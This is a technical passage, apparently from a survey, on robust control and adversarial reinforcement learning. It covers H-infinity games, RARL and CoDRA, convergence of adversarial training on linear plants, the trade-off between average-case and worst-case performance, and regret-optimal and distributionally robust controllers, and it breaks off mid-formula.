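A cap on the perturbation at each step allows wind to blow hard from the south-east at one moment and from the north-west at the next. *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) adds a second cap, on how much the perturbation may change between steps. This cap is usually a fifth of the first, so the adversary needs ten steps to go from full strength in one direction to full strength in the opposite direction. If the second cap is at least twice the first, it has no effect.

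In theory, this extra limit can only weaken the adversary, because it removes options, but the effect may be small. The worst current for the regulator's boat is steady, so an adversary limited to slow changes loses only the time it takes to reach full strength.

Limiting how much the perturbation could change between steps made some learned attacks stronger. Liang and colleagues attacked the agent WocaR-PPO, which had trained to resist perturbations with only a cap at each step. The attack did the most harm when the perturbation could change by at most 0.02 per step, and loosening that limit reduced the harm. They suggest that effective attacks are easier to find among fewer options. The adversary with more freedom therefore had not found its worst attack, and a good score against it overstated the agent's robustness.

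Their own method, GRAD, trains the agent against a mixture of adversaries from earlier rounds. On Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, GRAD scored 17 percent above the other methods when the only limit on the adversary's perturbations to the actions was a cap at each step, and 40 percent above when the perturbations also had to change slowly. GRAD's agent had trained against slowly changing perturbations, so part of the larger lead may come from training on the same kind of attack.

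### Bringing back the price

Long, Yu and colleagues (2024) return to the ratio from H-infinity control in *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*. They train a four-legged robot together with a disturber that pushes it, and constrain the ratio of the robot's cost to the strength of the force. The disturber uses the robot's current state to find the push that leaves it in what they call the "most unstable but recoverable state". They tested the method in simulation and on a real robot, including while it walked on its hind legs. Training can check the ratio only for forces that the disturber produces, so the constraint is weaker than a bound on the H-infinity norm.

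In 2025, Lee and Lee proposed adding a quadratic penalty on the disturbance to the reward and adjusting the penalty's weight during training. Their 2026 method, CoDRA, has no weight to choose or adjust. The adversary tries to increase the ratio of expected cost to expected squared force, with later steps discounted in both, and the controller tries to reduce it.

Lee and Lee take the logarithm of the ratio, so the adversary's parameters move in the direction

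(change in C)/C − (change in E)/E

Multiplying by C shows that this amounts to penalizing the adversary by C/E per unit of squared force. If the current cost is 12 and the squared force is 4, the penalty is 3 per unit, so a stronger push benefits the adversary only if it adds more than 3 to the cost for each extra unit. As the controller improves and C falls, the penalty shrinks, and the adversary has more reason to push harder. The controller's direction of improvement against a given adversary stays the same.

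When the plant starts away from its target, an adversary could make C/E, like the H-infinity ratio, arbitrarily large by shrinking its disturbance. Lee and Lee add 1 to the size of both totals when they scale the updates, which pulls the ratio towards 1 when the totals are small.

CoDRA has no formal H-infinity guarantee, because it measures the ratio for one trained adversary, not the largest ratio over all disturbances. The ratio can therefore be low even when that adversary has missed a harmful disturbance pattern.

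On the single pendulum, CoDRA had no clear advantage over ordinary training or RARL. On the double pendulum, where a fall ends the run and adds a penalty, it had the lowest average cost under every constant push that Lee and Lee tried. The table compares CoDRA with the best of six other methods at four of the push strengths, over 20 training runs.

| Constant push | CoDRA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
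| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random forces) |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random forces) |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |

At a push of 4, CoDRA fell in 8 percent of test runs, while RARL and the other methods in the main comparison fell in at least 54 percent. At a push of 6, beyond the adversary's training limit of 5, CoDRA's lead is small enough that chance could explain it. CoDRA also did badly when the upper link was twice as heavy as usual and the lower link half as heavy, with a cost of 6.17 compared with 1.65 for the agent trained with replaced actions. These tests all use constant pushes or changed masses, so none measures the worst case.

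### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

Force is a poor measure of strength when the adversary is another driver. A car that swerves into oncoming traffic may use no more energy than one that changes lanes, but it is much less likely to appear on the road. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) trains a driving policy against simulated traffic, and charges the adversary for departing from a model of how people normally drive. The charge is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The best adversary then chooses a manoeuvre Y with probability proportional to

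(probability of Y in normal traffic) × exp(−J/τ)

where J is the score that the driving policy would get when it meets Y.

Suppose another car normally cuts in 1 percent of the time, and the policy scores 4 when this happens and 10 otherwise. With τ = 10, the adversary cuts in 1.8 percent of the time. This rises to 17 percent with τ = 2 and 80 percent with τ = 1. A manoeuvre that never occurs in the traffic model still has zero probability at any positive τ, so the policy is never trained on dangers the model leaves out.

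This penalty is closely related to the penalty on energy. If the reference distribution is Gaussian noise with variance σ², shifting its mean by w gives a divergence of w²/(2σ²). The penalty per unit of energy is then τ/(2σ²), which plays the role of γ². The method also starts from a cap, in this case on the divergence, and converts it into a penalty in the same way as Lee and colleagues do for energy.

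### Too weak or too strong

If the adversary is too weak, the agent learns little more than it would without one. On the boat, γ² = 100 gives a gain of 0.623, barely above the regulator's 0.618. This may also be why RARL did only slightly better than ordinary training on Lee and Lee's single pendulum, where the adversary was far weaker than the motor.

An adversary can also be so strong that no controller could succeed, as on the boat when γ² is below 2. A control engineer can detect this from the Riccati recursion, but a learning agent's only evidence is that it keeps failing. If the pole falls within a few steps whatever the agent does, good and bad actions get nearly the same score, so the agent has little to learn from.

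The right strength also changes during training, since a disturbance that makes an untrained agent fail may barely affect a trained one. QARL therefore raises the adversary's strength gradually. Another option is to slow the adversary's learning. When Tessler and colleagues trained with replaced actions, they gave the agent ten updates for each update of the adversary. In theory, the result should not depend on which player learns faster in this formulation, but performance fell when they gave the adversary more updates instead. They suggest that the agent may have received too few updates in total, or that the stronger adversary may have driven training towards a poor solution sooner. Slowing the adversary's learning does not reduce its budget, so it cannot help if that budget makes the task impossible.

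## Does adversarial training reach the equilibrium?

The Riccati equation gives the equilibrium for a linear plant with a quadratic cost, so we can measure how close adversarial training comes to it, which we can't do on a real robot, where the equilibrium is unknown. In 2020 Zhang, Hu and Başar therefore ran RARL's alternating updates on linear plants, using exact gradients to rule out sampling noise. They found that the updates easily made the plant unstable.

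### A start that the adversary can break

Their main example has one state variable:

x(t+1) = 2.7x(t) − 0.45u(t) − 0.15w(t)

The cost per step is x² + u² − 2.0736w², so γ is 1.44. The policies are u = −Kx and w = −Lx, and each step multiplies the state by

2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L

(K is negative here because the control enters with a minus sign.) At the equilibrium, K is −5.4957 and L is 0.8834.

With no adversary, any K between −8.22 and −3.78 keeps the plant stable. K = −4.6 seems a reasonable start because it shrinks the state to 0.63 of its size at each step, but it leaves the adversary's payoff without a maximum. When the adversary starts to learn, its payoff from x = 1 rises from 37 at L = 0 to 51 at L = 1, 103 at L = 2 and 513 at L = 2.4, and at L = 2.47 the state stops shrinking. The payoff is unbounded because, according to the frequency response for K = −4.6, a steady push does 3.64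 units of harm per unit of energy, while the adversary's penalty is only 2.07 per unit.

K must therefore meet what Zhang, Hu and Başar call the robust stability condition. It must stabilise the plant on its own and keep the H-infinity norm below γ, so that the adversary has a finite best response. On this plant the condition holds for K between about −6.66 and −4.95, just over a third of the stabilising range.

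### A good start can fail as well

K = −6.6 meets the condition. It overcorrects, so the state changes sign at every step, and the adversary's best response, L = −2.56, makes the swings larger. The plant is still stable. RARL then freezes the adversary and trains the protagonist, whose total cost from x = 1 depends on K as follows.

| K | Each step multiplies the state by | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
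| −6.6 | −0.65 | 54.1 |
| −5 | 0.07 | 12.5 |
| −4 | 0.52 | 4.6 |
| −3.5 | 0.74 | −0.8 |
| −3 | 0.97 | −53.7 |

The cost keeps falling until K reaches −2.92, where the plant becomes unstable. The payoff subtracts 2.0736w² from the protagonist's cost, and the frozen adversary's push w is proportional to the state x. When the protagonist lets the state grow, the subtracted term therefore grows by more than the larger state adds to the cost. The continuous boat's controller gained in the same way by switching off its engine.

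This particular failure depends on the penalty for the adversary's force. Pinto and colleagues capped the force but did not penalize it, so their protagonists could not gain from such a penalty. Their version still has the general problem that the best response to a fixed opponent can be a bad policy against any other.

### Training the adversary to the end

The remedy is a double loop. For each K, an inner loop trains the adversary until it has found its best response. The protagonist then takes one small gradient step, and the inner loop starts again. Zhang, Hu and Başar proved that if the first K meets the robust stability condition and the step size is at most

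1/(2‖R + BᵀP̃B‖)

then every later K meets the condition too, and K converges to the equilibrium. (R is the weight on the control, and P̃ is the enlarged weight on future error, which the one-step game called F.) After N steps the remaining error is of order 1/N. The inner loop converges faster, cutting its error by at least a fixed fraction at each step.

In the example, starting at K = −6.6 and keeping the largest step size that the theorem allows there takes K to −5.78, −5.66 and then −5.59. Recomputing the largest safe step size each time gives −5.78, −5.52 and −5.496, the last of which is almost exact. In larger plants, the corresponding fast method needs the plant's equations, which a reviewer of Zhang, Hu and Başar's paper called a major weakness for work aimed at reinforcement learning. Another reviewer regretted that the paper covers only controllers that measure the full state.

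Schedules that need less computation, such as one update for each player in turn, also tended to converge from a start that met the condition, though their convergence is unproven. If the start fails the condition, the designer can first adjust K to lower the norm. This worked from a start of −4.6, and single alternating updates then reached the equilibrium.

The algorithm in the theorem trains the adversary fully between protagonist updates, but Tessler and colleagues got better results by giving the protagonist ten updates for each adversary update. The starting point probably explains the difference. A freshly initialised network cannot balance a pole, so it is comparable to K = −4.6 or worse, and a fully trained adversary would only knock the pole over. Lee and Lee also observe that RARL's adversary can converge faster than the protagonist.

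### Searching for the policy directly

Later work extended the theory to learning from data. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2021) gives a nested method that needs no model and converges to the equilibrium of a linear-quadratic game, again at a rate slower than geometric. *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proves the first bound on how many samples a policy-gradient method needs in such games when the task has a fixed length.

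The difficulty in these proofs is showing that the controller stays robust while it learns. An ordinary regulator's cost goes to infinity as K approaches instability, so an algorithm that lowers the cost at every step can never make the system unstable. In the game, the worst-case cost stays finite up to the edge of the robust range. On the example plant, starting from x = 1, it is 34 at the equilibrium and only 48 at the edge, K = −4.95, but it is unbounded just beyond. Lowering the cost at every step is therefore not enough, and the proofs have to show that the particular update rule keeps K within the robust range.

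Another approach drops the second learner. *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes H-infinity control as minimising the norm directly over K. The norm does go to infinity at the edge of stability, but it has kinks as a function of K. On the example plant, its minimum is 0.912 at K = −6, where the controller cancels the whole error in one step, as the boat's gain of 1 did. The slope jumps from −0.56 to 0.26 there, so the gradient is undefined at the best controller.

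In 2022 Xingang Guo and Bin Hu proved that for controllers that measure the state, every point where this function is stationary, in a sense that allows for kinks, is a global minimum. Their algorithm reaches the minimum, but they could not say how fast the norm approaches its best value. Wang and Tang (2026), in *Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Convex Liftings*, supplied a rate in August 2026. They assume that

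- the plant is linear, moves in discrete steps and starts at rest;
- the control can steer it to any state, and the disturbance can push it in every direction;
- the cost penalises every state variable and every input;
- the first K stabilises the plant;
- the algorithm can evaluate the norm exactly for any K it tries.

The algorithm changes K slightly in a random direction and its opposite, and estimates a slope from the two norms. It also charges for moving far from the last accepted K, which makes each subproblem convex. With probability at least 1 − δ, every K it tries keeps the plant stable, and the final norm is within ε of the best possible after a number of evaluations of order

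(n_u n_x/ε³) ln(1/(εδ))

where n_u and n_x are the numbers of inputs and state variables. Halving the error thus takes a little over eight times as many evaluations. Earlier rates applied to finding a nearly stationary point, which does not by itself mean a nearly optimal norm. Exact evaluation is a strong assumption, because it means that someone has already solved the adversary's problem for each K. Wang and Tang leave noisy evaluations to future work.

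Most controllers receive only partial measurements of the plant's state and keep an internal state. Soleymani and Jaillet (September 2026) study this case in *Algorithmic Optimality Guarantees for Nonsmooth H∞ Output-Feedback Policy Search*, for continuous time and a controller with as many state variables as the plant. They assume that both the control and the disturbance can reach every state, and that the state can be recovered from the measurements alone and from the penalised output alone. They prove that, within a suitable bounded set of controllers, a controller's H∞ norm exceeds the best in the set by at most a constant C times the size of the smallest slope at that controller. A controller where this slope is nearly zero is therefore nearly optimal within the set.

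To turn this into a rate, Soleymani and Jaillet add an assumption about how much the slopes can change within a distance δ, and call that change ψ(δ). A known algorithm then gets within C(ε + ψ(δ)) of the best norm after roughly 1/(δε³) evaluations. This result is weaker than Wang and Tang's. Close to a kink, ψ(δ) can be as large as the jump in the slope, and Soleymani and Jaillet acknowledge that they have not proved that any particular algorithm stays inside the set. When the plant's equations are available, they recommend bisection on γ, where each test is a convex problem and the number of tests grows only logarithmically in 1/ε.

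### Why neural networks can go round in circles

None of these proofs covers a neural network controlling a nonlinear robot, and gradient training can fail there even when an equilibrium exists. Suppose the payoff is uw, the controller lowers it by changing u, and the adversary raises it by changing w. The equilibrium is u = w = 0. Starting from (1, 1), let the players take turns, each with a gradient step of size 1. The pairs are

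(0, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1), (0, −1), (1, 0), (1, 1)

and then the sequence repeats forever. Each player improves against the opponent's latest choice, but that improvement changes what the opponent wants to do next. If both players move at the same time, they spiral outwards.

Penalizing the disturbance damps this motion. With the payoff uw − w² and steps of ½, u shrinks by a quarter in each round after the first. RARL caps the disturbance instead of penalizing it, so it loses this source of stability.

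There may also be no pair of fixed policies to converge to, as with the boat in a capped current. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot that walks east while the adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. Against one deterministic adversary, the robot learns to lean into the wind that this adversary always sends. Policies are usually randomised by adding independent noise to each action, but this doesn't help much. The noise averages out over time, so the robot never has to prepare for a strong, steady wind whose direction it doesn't know in advance.

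For general payoffs, computation is also an obstacle. In 2021 Constantinos Daskalakis, Stratis Skoulakis and Manolis Zampetakis proved that when the payoff is neither convex for one player nor concave for the other, and the players' choices are constrained, a method that uses only payoffs and gradients can need exponentially many evaluations to find even an approximate local solution. No such method can therefore be guaranteed to work efficiently on every game of this kind, but particular games can still be easy. For example, the double loop solves the linear-quadratic game, even though its payoff is neither convex in one player's gain nor concave in the other's. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also cite a convergence proof for zero-sum Markov games with finitely many states and actions, where the two players learn at different speeds.

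### Agents that know only one opponent

If training had found the equilibrium, the protagonist's guaranteed score would hold against any adversary with the same budget. Vinitsky and colleagues tested this by training several pairs from different random starts, then matching each protagonist with the adversaries from the other runs. Protagonists scored well against their own adversary but very badly against the others. The training curve didn't show this because it records only the score against the protagonist's own adversary. Adam Gleave and colleagues had already found that agents trained by reinforcement learning in zero-sum games can fail against an adversary other than the one they trained with.

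Vinitsky and colleagues then trained each protagonist against a small population of adversaries, drawing one at random for each episode. A protagonist that specialises against one adversary is vulnerable to another. Protagonists trained against three adversaries coped when those adversaries were swapped for others. The table shows rewards, averaged over ten training runs, for agents tested on robots with altered friction that they had not trained on. The adversaries acted through the robot's own motors, with a quarter of the motors' strength.

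| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Random mass and friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

The population of adversaries helped a lot on Hopper and somewhat on Half-Cheetah. On Ant it made almost no difference, and five adversaries did no better than one. On a separate set of Hopper tests that varied mass and friction together, training with a single adversary lowered the reward by 7 percent. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that RARL did better in its original tests because its designers had picked the points of attack by hand.

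On Hopper, reward peaked with three adversaries and gradually declined as the population grew towards eleven. Total training was fixed, so each adversary in a larger population trained less, and the agent learns little from weak adversaries. It is unclear why populations help. They may approximate a randomised adversary, or they may just make it more likely that at least one adversary is strong.

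### Letting the protagonist lead

A worst-case guarantee requires only a policy that does well when the protagonist commits first and the adversary responds, not a saddle point. Game theorists call a game with this order of play a leader–follower game, or Stackelberg game. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) applies this idea to RARL.

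In the game with payoff uw, suppose w may lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The follower answers a positive u with 1 and a negative u with −1, so the leader only has to minimise |u|. This is easy, and the cycle disappears. The double loop is also a leader–follower method, because the protagonist moves only after the adversary has finished responding.

This argument requires the follower to find its best response, which a deep network may not do. If the follower gets stuck, the leader optimises against a weaker opponent than the argument requires. The best response can also jump, as it does at u = 0, in which case a gradient step that assumes a smooth response overshoots.

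### Building the guarantee into training

Another remedy uses the dissipation inequality and its stored quantity V. *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee* (2019) trains a disturber that is penalised for the disturbances it applies, and uses a learned function like V to guide the controller. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (Zhai, Luo and colleagues, 2022) penalises both players for violating the inequality. The penalty discourages the adversary from attacks that would destabilise the robot and pushes the protagonist towards stability.

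Zhai and colleagues tested policies on 100 combinations of masses. Compared with RARL, the success rate rose from 73 to 77 percent on a pendulum, from 41 to 44 on a double pendulum, from 83 to 87 on HalfCheetah and from 20 to 38 on Hopper. The penalty seems useful, but it doesn't guarantee the bound on the gain. The theorem requires the stored quantity to be non-negative, but their network is trained to predict the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. The advantage is negative for about as many actions as it is positive. A penalty also discourages violations without ruling them out. *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees* (2024) tried a similar penalty with a stored quantity that could not be negative, and reports inconsistent performance across examples.

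A proof requires checking the inequality in every state of some region. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) does this with α,β-CROWN, a program that proves bounds on the outputs of neural networks. On a plant whose equations contain the sine of an angle, the certified region was 78 times as large as the region certified by an older method based on matrix inequalities. Most of the gain came from the stronger verifier, which certified a region 51 times as large before any training. Training the stored quantity raised this to 68 times, and training the controller with it raised it to 78. The bound holds for every disturbance that keeps the plant inside the region, which practice against adversaries alone cannot prove.

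### What a fresh adversary can show

Without such a certificate, researchers usually rely on tests against a freshly trained adversary. Write J(π, μ) for the loss of protagonist π against adversary μ. Whatever adversary μ̂ the training finds,

J(π, μ̂) ≤ max over μ of J(π, μ)

so the measured loss is a lower bound on the worst case, apart from sampling error. Every failure it finds is real. A low loss can mean that the protagonist is robust or that the adversary learned badly, and the number alone cannot distinguish the two.

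A learned adversary can fall far short of the worst case even on the plant with one state variable. With K = −6.6, the true worst case is an alternating push, which produces a cost of 1.88 per unit of energy. A tester whose adversary had learned only to push steadily would measure 0.62. On a linear plant, an engineer can catch this mistake by computing the H-infinity norm.

Finding a strong adversary for a walking robot takes careful design. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* penalises the adversary for every moment the robot stays up and adds auxiliary rewards to help it find failures. Unconstrained adversaries jump between extreme pushes, so the method also limits how sharply their output can change with the robot's state. These limits make the attacks more realistic, and a less constrained adversary could still cause any failure found under them.

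Comparisons between training methods need the same care, because a policy can score well when the adversary's learning algorithm fails to find a strong attack that exists. Testers can reduce this risk by training several adversaries against each protagonist, with different algorithms and starting points, and reporting the highest loss, which gives a tighter lower bound on the worst-case loss than the average does.

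## How much ordinary performance does worst-case design cost?

The boat's regulator has the lowest average cost in random currents, and a gain of 1 has the lowest worst-case cost per unit of disturbance energy. A designer who wants some of both can choose a gain in between. For K between 0 and 1,

average cost per step = (1 + K²)/(1 − (1 − K)²)

worst energy ratio = 1 + 1/K²

The average cost is for noise with variance one, and the worst disturbance is a steady current. The last column of the table is the rise in average cost since the previous row divided by the fall in the worst ratio.

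| Gain K | Design | Average cost | Worst ratio | Cost of each unit of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.618 | Regulator | 1.618 | 3.618 | – |
| 0.725 | γ² = 5 | 1.650 | 2.904 | 0.05 |
| 0.823 | γ² = 3 | 1.731 | 2.477 | 0.19 |
| 1 | γ² = 2 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 0.56 |

The first step cuts the worst ratio by 20 percent and raises the average cost by only 2 percent. The last step cuts the worst ratio by another 19 percent but raises the average cost by 16 percent.

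Small changes toward the worst-case design barely raise the average cost at first, because that cost is lowest at the regulator's gain and its slope there is zero. Raising the gain from 0.618 to 0.628 adds only 0.0003 to the average cost and lowers the worst ratio by 0.08. The same reasoning applies to other linear plants, as long as some small change to the regulator lowers the worst ratio.

### Which plants pay most

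Lee and colleagues prove that, for large γ, the extra average cost lies between two multiples of 1/γ⁴. On the boat it is 0.0070 at γ² = 10 and 0.0016 at γ² = 20, so doubling γ² cuts it to about a quarter. This happens because the worst-case controller's gain differs from the regulator's by an amount roughly proportional to 1/γ², and the average cost rises with the square of that difference.

These bounds apply to designs that give up little ordinary performance. The lower bound, for instance, requires γ to be at least the H-infinity norm that the regulator achieves. For the boat, this means γ² must be at least 3.618, which excludes the last two rows of the table.

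The multiples depend on the plant. The upper bound grows when the plant is hard to control. Lee and colleagues measure this with the controllability gramian, the sum of AᵗBBᵀ(Aᵗ)ᵀ over a number of steps. Its smallest singular value measures how far an input of limited energy can move the state in the direction hardest to reach. The lower bound grows when disturbances of limited energy can move the state far even under the regulator.

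Suppose the boat has a weaker engine, so that each unit of input moves it only half a metre. The regulator's average cost is then 2.56 and its worst ratio is 10.56, while the most robust controller brings both to 5. Full robustness raises the average cost by 95 percent, compared with 24 percent for the stronger engine. But it also cuts the worst ratio by more than half, so robustness may be most needed in the plants where it raises the average cost most.

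Lee and colleagues tested this on a plant with a position and a speed. The engine changes only the speed, and each step adds ρ times the speed to the position, so a small ρ makes the position hard to control. As they raised ρ from 0.3 to 1.2, the gap between the regulator's cost and the robust controller's cost shrank steadily. The costs themselves eventually stopped falling, because a larger ρ also makes disturbances to the speed affect the position more.

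They also simulated the pitching motion of a Boeing 747 with a controller designed for random noise plus a limited adversary. In pure white noise, the regulator performed best and their controller came close. When the noise had a slowly drifting mean, their controller performed better than the regulator, an H-infinity controller and a mixed design. This result is stronger evidence for the method than its better performance against the adversary it was designed for.

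Incomplete measurements increase the loss of ordinary performance. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove similar bounds for state estimation in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*. These bounds depend on observability, which describes how well the measurements reveal the state, instead of controllability. In their simulations, the trade-off was worse for a plant that was both hard to control and hard to observe than for a plant with only one of these problems.

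### Minimising the average under a worst-case limit

The game produces a controller with a higher average cost than its guarantee requires. The design for γ² = 3 has a worst ratio of 2.477, below the limit of 3 that the designer asked for, and this unused margin raises the average cost.

Mixed H2/H-infinity control instead minimises the average cost among all controllers whose norm is at most γ. If the boat's worst ratio is allowed to reach 3, the best constant gain is 1/√2, or 0.707. Its average cost is 1.641, only 1.4 percent above the regulator's, whereas the average cost with the game's gain of 0.823 is 7 percent above the regulator's.

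A controller with memory can do slightly better, but the best one cannot be built exactly. Megretski proved that whenever the limit on the norm affects the design, the optimal mixed controller is non-rational, meaning that no finite number of state variables can reproduce it. Malik, Kargin and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Infinite-Horizon Mixed H2/H∞ Control*, give the first exact solution for tasks that never end. They show that a finite set of numbers can still describe the optimal controller, and they show how to find the closest controller with a chosen number of state variables. They prove that their algorithm converges for plants with one state variable, but rely on numerical tests for larger plants.

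### Competing with hindsight

An H-infinity controller has no incentive to do well against mild disturbances, because only the worst ratio counts. Regret-optimal control takes into account how much harm was avoidable. Goel and Hassibi (2020), in *Regret-optimal control in dynamic environments*, compare the controller's cost with that of the best inputs anyone could have chosen with the whole disturbance known in advance. The controller minimises the largest value of

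(its cost − cost with hindsight) / (energy of w)

In the boat example, a controller that knows the current in advance can cancel a steady push of one metre per step at a cost of 1 per step. The regulator's cost is 3.618, so its regret is 2.618. An alternating current is easy to handle with advance knowledge, at a cost of 0.2 per step, but a controller with a gain of 1 has a cost of 2, so its regret is 1.8.

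Goel and Hassibi turn the problem into an ordinary H-infinity problem for a plant with twice as many state variables. The resulting controller adds a weighted sum of past disturbances to the regulator's input, so it can respond to a current that persists.

Sabag, Lale and colleagues (2021), in *Regret-Optimal LQR Control*, derive an explicit formula for tasks without an end. For the boat, it gives a regret of 1.371 at every frequency, an average cost of 1.818 and a worst ratio of 2.371. A constant gain of 0.854 has the same worst ratio and a lower average cost, 1.767, but its largest regret is slightly higher, at 1.49. A designer who cares only about average cost and worst ratio would therefore choose the constant gain.

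Sabag and colleagues compared the controllers on standard models of an aircraft, a helicopter and a chemical reactor. The table also includes the boat and gives each cost as a multiple of the regulator's.

| Plant | H-infinity: average | H-infinity: worst | Regret-optimal: average | Regret-optimal: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 1.24 | 0.55 | 1.12 | 0.66 |
| Aircraft | 88 | 0.81 | 1.17 | 0.84 |
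| Helicopter | 120 | 0.42 | 66 | 0.52 |
| Reactor | 17 | 0.30 | 13 | 0.36 |

On the aircraft, the regret-optimal controller achieves most of the possible worst-case improvement with an average cost 17 percent above the regulator's, while the H-infinity controller's average cost is 88 times the regulator's. In the results Sabag and colleagues report, the regret-optimal controller's average cost is 66 times the regulator's on the helicopter and 13 times on the reactor, so these two cases do not support their description of it as generally close to the best on both measures.

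The H-infinity figures are so high because the controller minimises only the peak. On the helicopter its average cost equals its worst ratio, as on the boat with a gain of 1, so ordinary noise does as much harm as the worst disturbance of the same energy. These designs also use the smallest feasible γ. On the boat, the final reduction to that value raised the average cost the most, so a slightly larger γ might avoid much of the increase on these plants too.

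In Sabag and colleagues' tests on a Boeing 747 model, the best controller depended on the disturbance. The regulator did best in white noise. The regret-optimal controller did best when they added a small constant push, and the H-infinity controller did best when they doubled the power of that push. The regret-optimal controller was close to the best in the other two tests.

### When the noise distribution is uncertain

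A designer may expect random disturbances without being sure of their distribution. In distributionally robust control, the adversary chooses that distribution, within a limit. In *The Distributionally Robust Infinite-Horizon LQR*, Hajar, Kargin and colleagues (2024) let the adversary choose any distribution within a Wasserstein distance r of the expected one. This distance is the smallest root-mean-square change that turns disturbances drawn from one distribution into draws from the other. When r = 0, the best controller is the linear-quadratic regulator. As r goes to infinity, the best controller approaches the H-infinity controller.

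A penalty on the squared change can replace the limit, as it can with a cap on energy. For the regulator's boat, with a penalty of 10 per unit, the adversary multiplies the steady part of the noise by 1.57 and the alternating part by only 1.08. It strengthens the noise at every frequency, but most at the frequencies to which the boat responds most. The best controller is again non-rational, and Hajar and colleagues approximate it.

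In practice, the expected distribution often comes from recorded data. *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (Martin and Belgioioso, 2026) bounds how much the adversary can then raise a fixed controller's cost. If the recorded disturbances are uncorrelated and have variance one, the worst-case cost at radius r is at most (1 + r)² times the average cost on the data, so a radius of 0.1 allows an increase of at most 21 percent.

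They also compare the robust controller with the best linear controller for the true distribution, which the designer doesn't know. For small r the extra cost grows at most in proportion to r, and for larger r at most in proportion to r². To guarantee a small extra cost, their proof requires a number of recorded runs that grows as 1/ε^d, where ε is the tolerated extra cost as a share of the best controller's cost and d is the number of random quantities in one run. For a boat with a noisy position sensor and a ten-step task, d is 20, so halving ε multiplies the required number of runs by about a million. This is an upper bound, so fewer runs may be enough.

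### Why some trained agents gain

Worst-case design can't lower the regulator's average cost. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), however, the best policies beat ordinary training on two of five robot tasks, even when tested without an adversary. Ordinary training had not found the best possible policy on those two tasks, but that doesn't explain why training with an adversary helps.

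Lee and Lee found a much larger gain on their double pendulum, where the cost without disturbances was 0.08 for their method, CoDRA, and about 2.4 for ordinary training. Training with random masses or random forces gave a cost of about 1. Every test started within 0.01 of the upright position, and each fall added a penalty of 10. Most of the 2.4 therefore probably comes from falls, which makes ordinary training a weak baseline on this task.

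Better exploration could explain part of the gain, because random forces cut the cost by more than half without a learned opponent. Exploration may also have helped RARL. But a learned opponent is not enough by itself, because RARL did worse than random forces even though its adversary pushed on the same link with the same maximum force as CoDRA's. CoDRA also rescales the controller's updates, and Lee and Lee did not test this rescaling without an adversary, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gain comes from the adversary.

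Tessler and colleagues suggest that training against an adversary acts as regularisation, which keeps an agent from relying on fragile strategies. To test this, they let the agent collect experience without interference, then trained it with the adversarial objective. When the adversary blended its actions with the agent's, most of the gain remained, which supports the regularisation explanation. When the adversary replaced the agent's actions, the gain disappeared unless the adversary also interfered during collection. Agents trained with replacement also beat the baseline on the Hopper robot without added exploration noise, so in that method the adversary seems to provide some of the exploration.

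Tuning may also have contributed to the gains. On Hopper, Tessler and colleagues tried combinations of five adversary strengths, four update ratios and three kinds of exploration noise. Ordinary training has only the noise to tune, so the adversarial methods had more chances at a good result. But the researchers then used the settings chosen on Hopper, unchanged, on other robots and still saw gains on most of them, so tuning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

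Comparisons from 2025 are mixed. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that its method outperforms the baselines with and without an adversary, but it reports worse results for agents trained with noisy actions. On the four-legged Ant robot, noise helped against two learned adversaries, but the agent learned more slowly and did worse than an ordinarily trained agent under other disturbances. The inconsistent benefit from noise suggests that extra exploration is not the main cause of the method's gains.

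When ordinary training already works well, adversarial training has less to improve and can make performance worse, as training with replaced and blended actions did on Lee and Lee's single pendulum. CoDRA's undisturbed cost there was also higher than RARL's, but it varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance.

The effect on ordinary performance also depends on how strong the attack is in each state. A push that a robot can withstand while upright may make a fall unavoidable when it is already leaning. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the attack's strength using an estimate of how critical the current state is, so that the agent can still complete the task. At intermediate settings, agents trained this way withstood a wide range of attack strengths and kept their performance without attacks. They did better than agents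 trained with fixed or random attack strengths, so some of the losses in earlier work may come from attacks that made the task impossible.

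## What if the adversary corrupts what the agent observes?

H-infinity control treats sensor errors, like those at LIGO, as disturbances and penalizes their energy at the same rate as any other disturbance's. Reinforcement learning researchers have developed a separate theory in which the adversary changes only the agent's observations, not the plant.

### The game with a noisy sensor

Bernhard's encyclopedia article describes the linear game. The disturbance w now enters both the plant and the measurement y:

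dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Dw

y = Cx + Ew

The payoff still accumulates at the rate xᵀQx + uᵀRu − γ²|w|², but the controller can use only the measurements it has received so far. To keep the formulas short, suppose that separate components of w drive the plant and the sensor, and that the units make EEᵀ the identity matrix. For a game without an end, the controller can then guarantee the level γ if there are positive definite matrices P and Σ with

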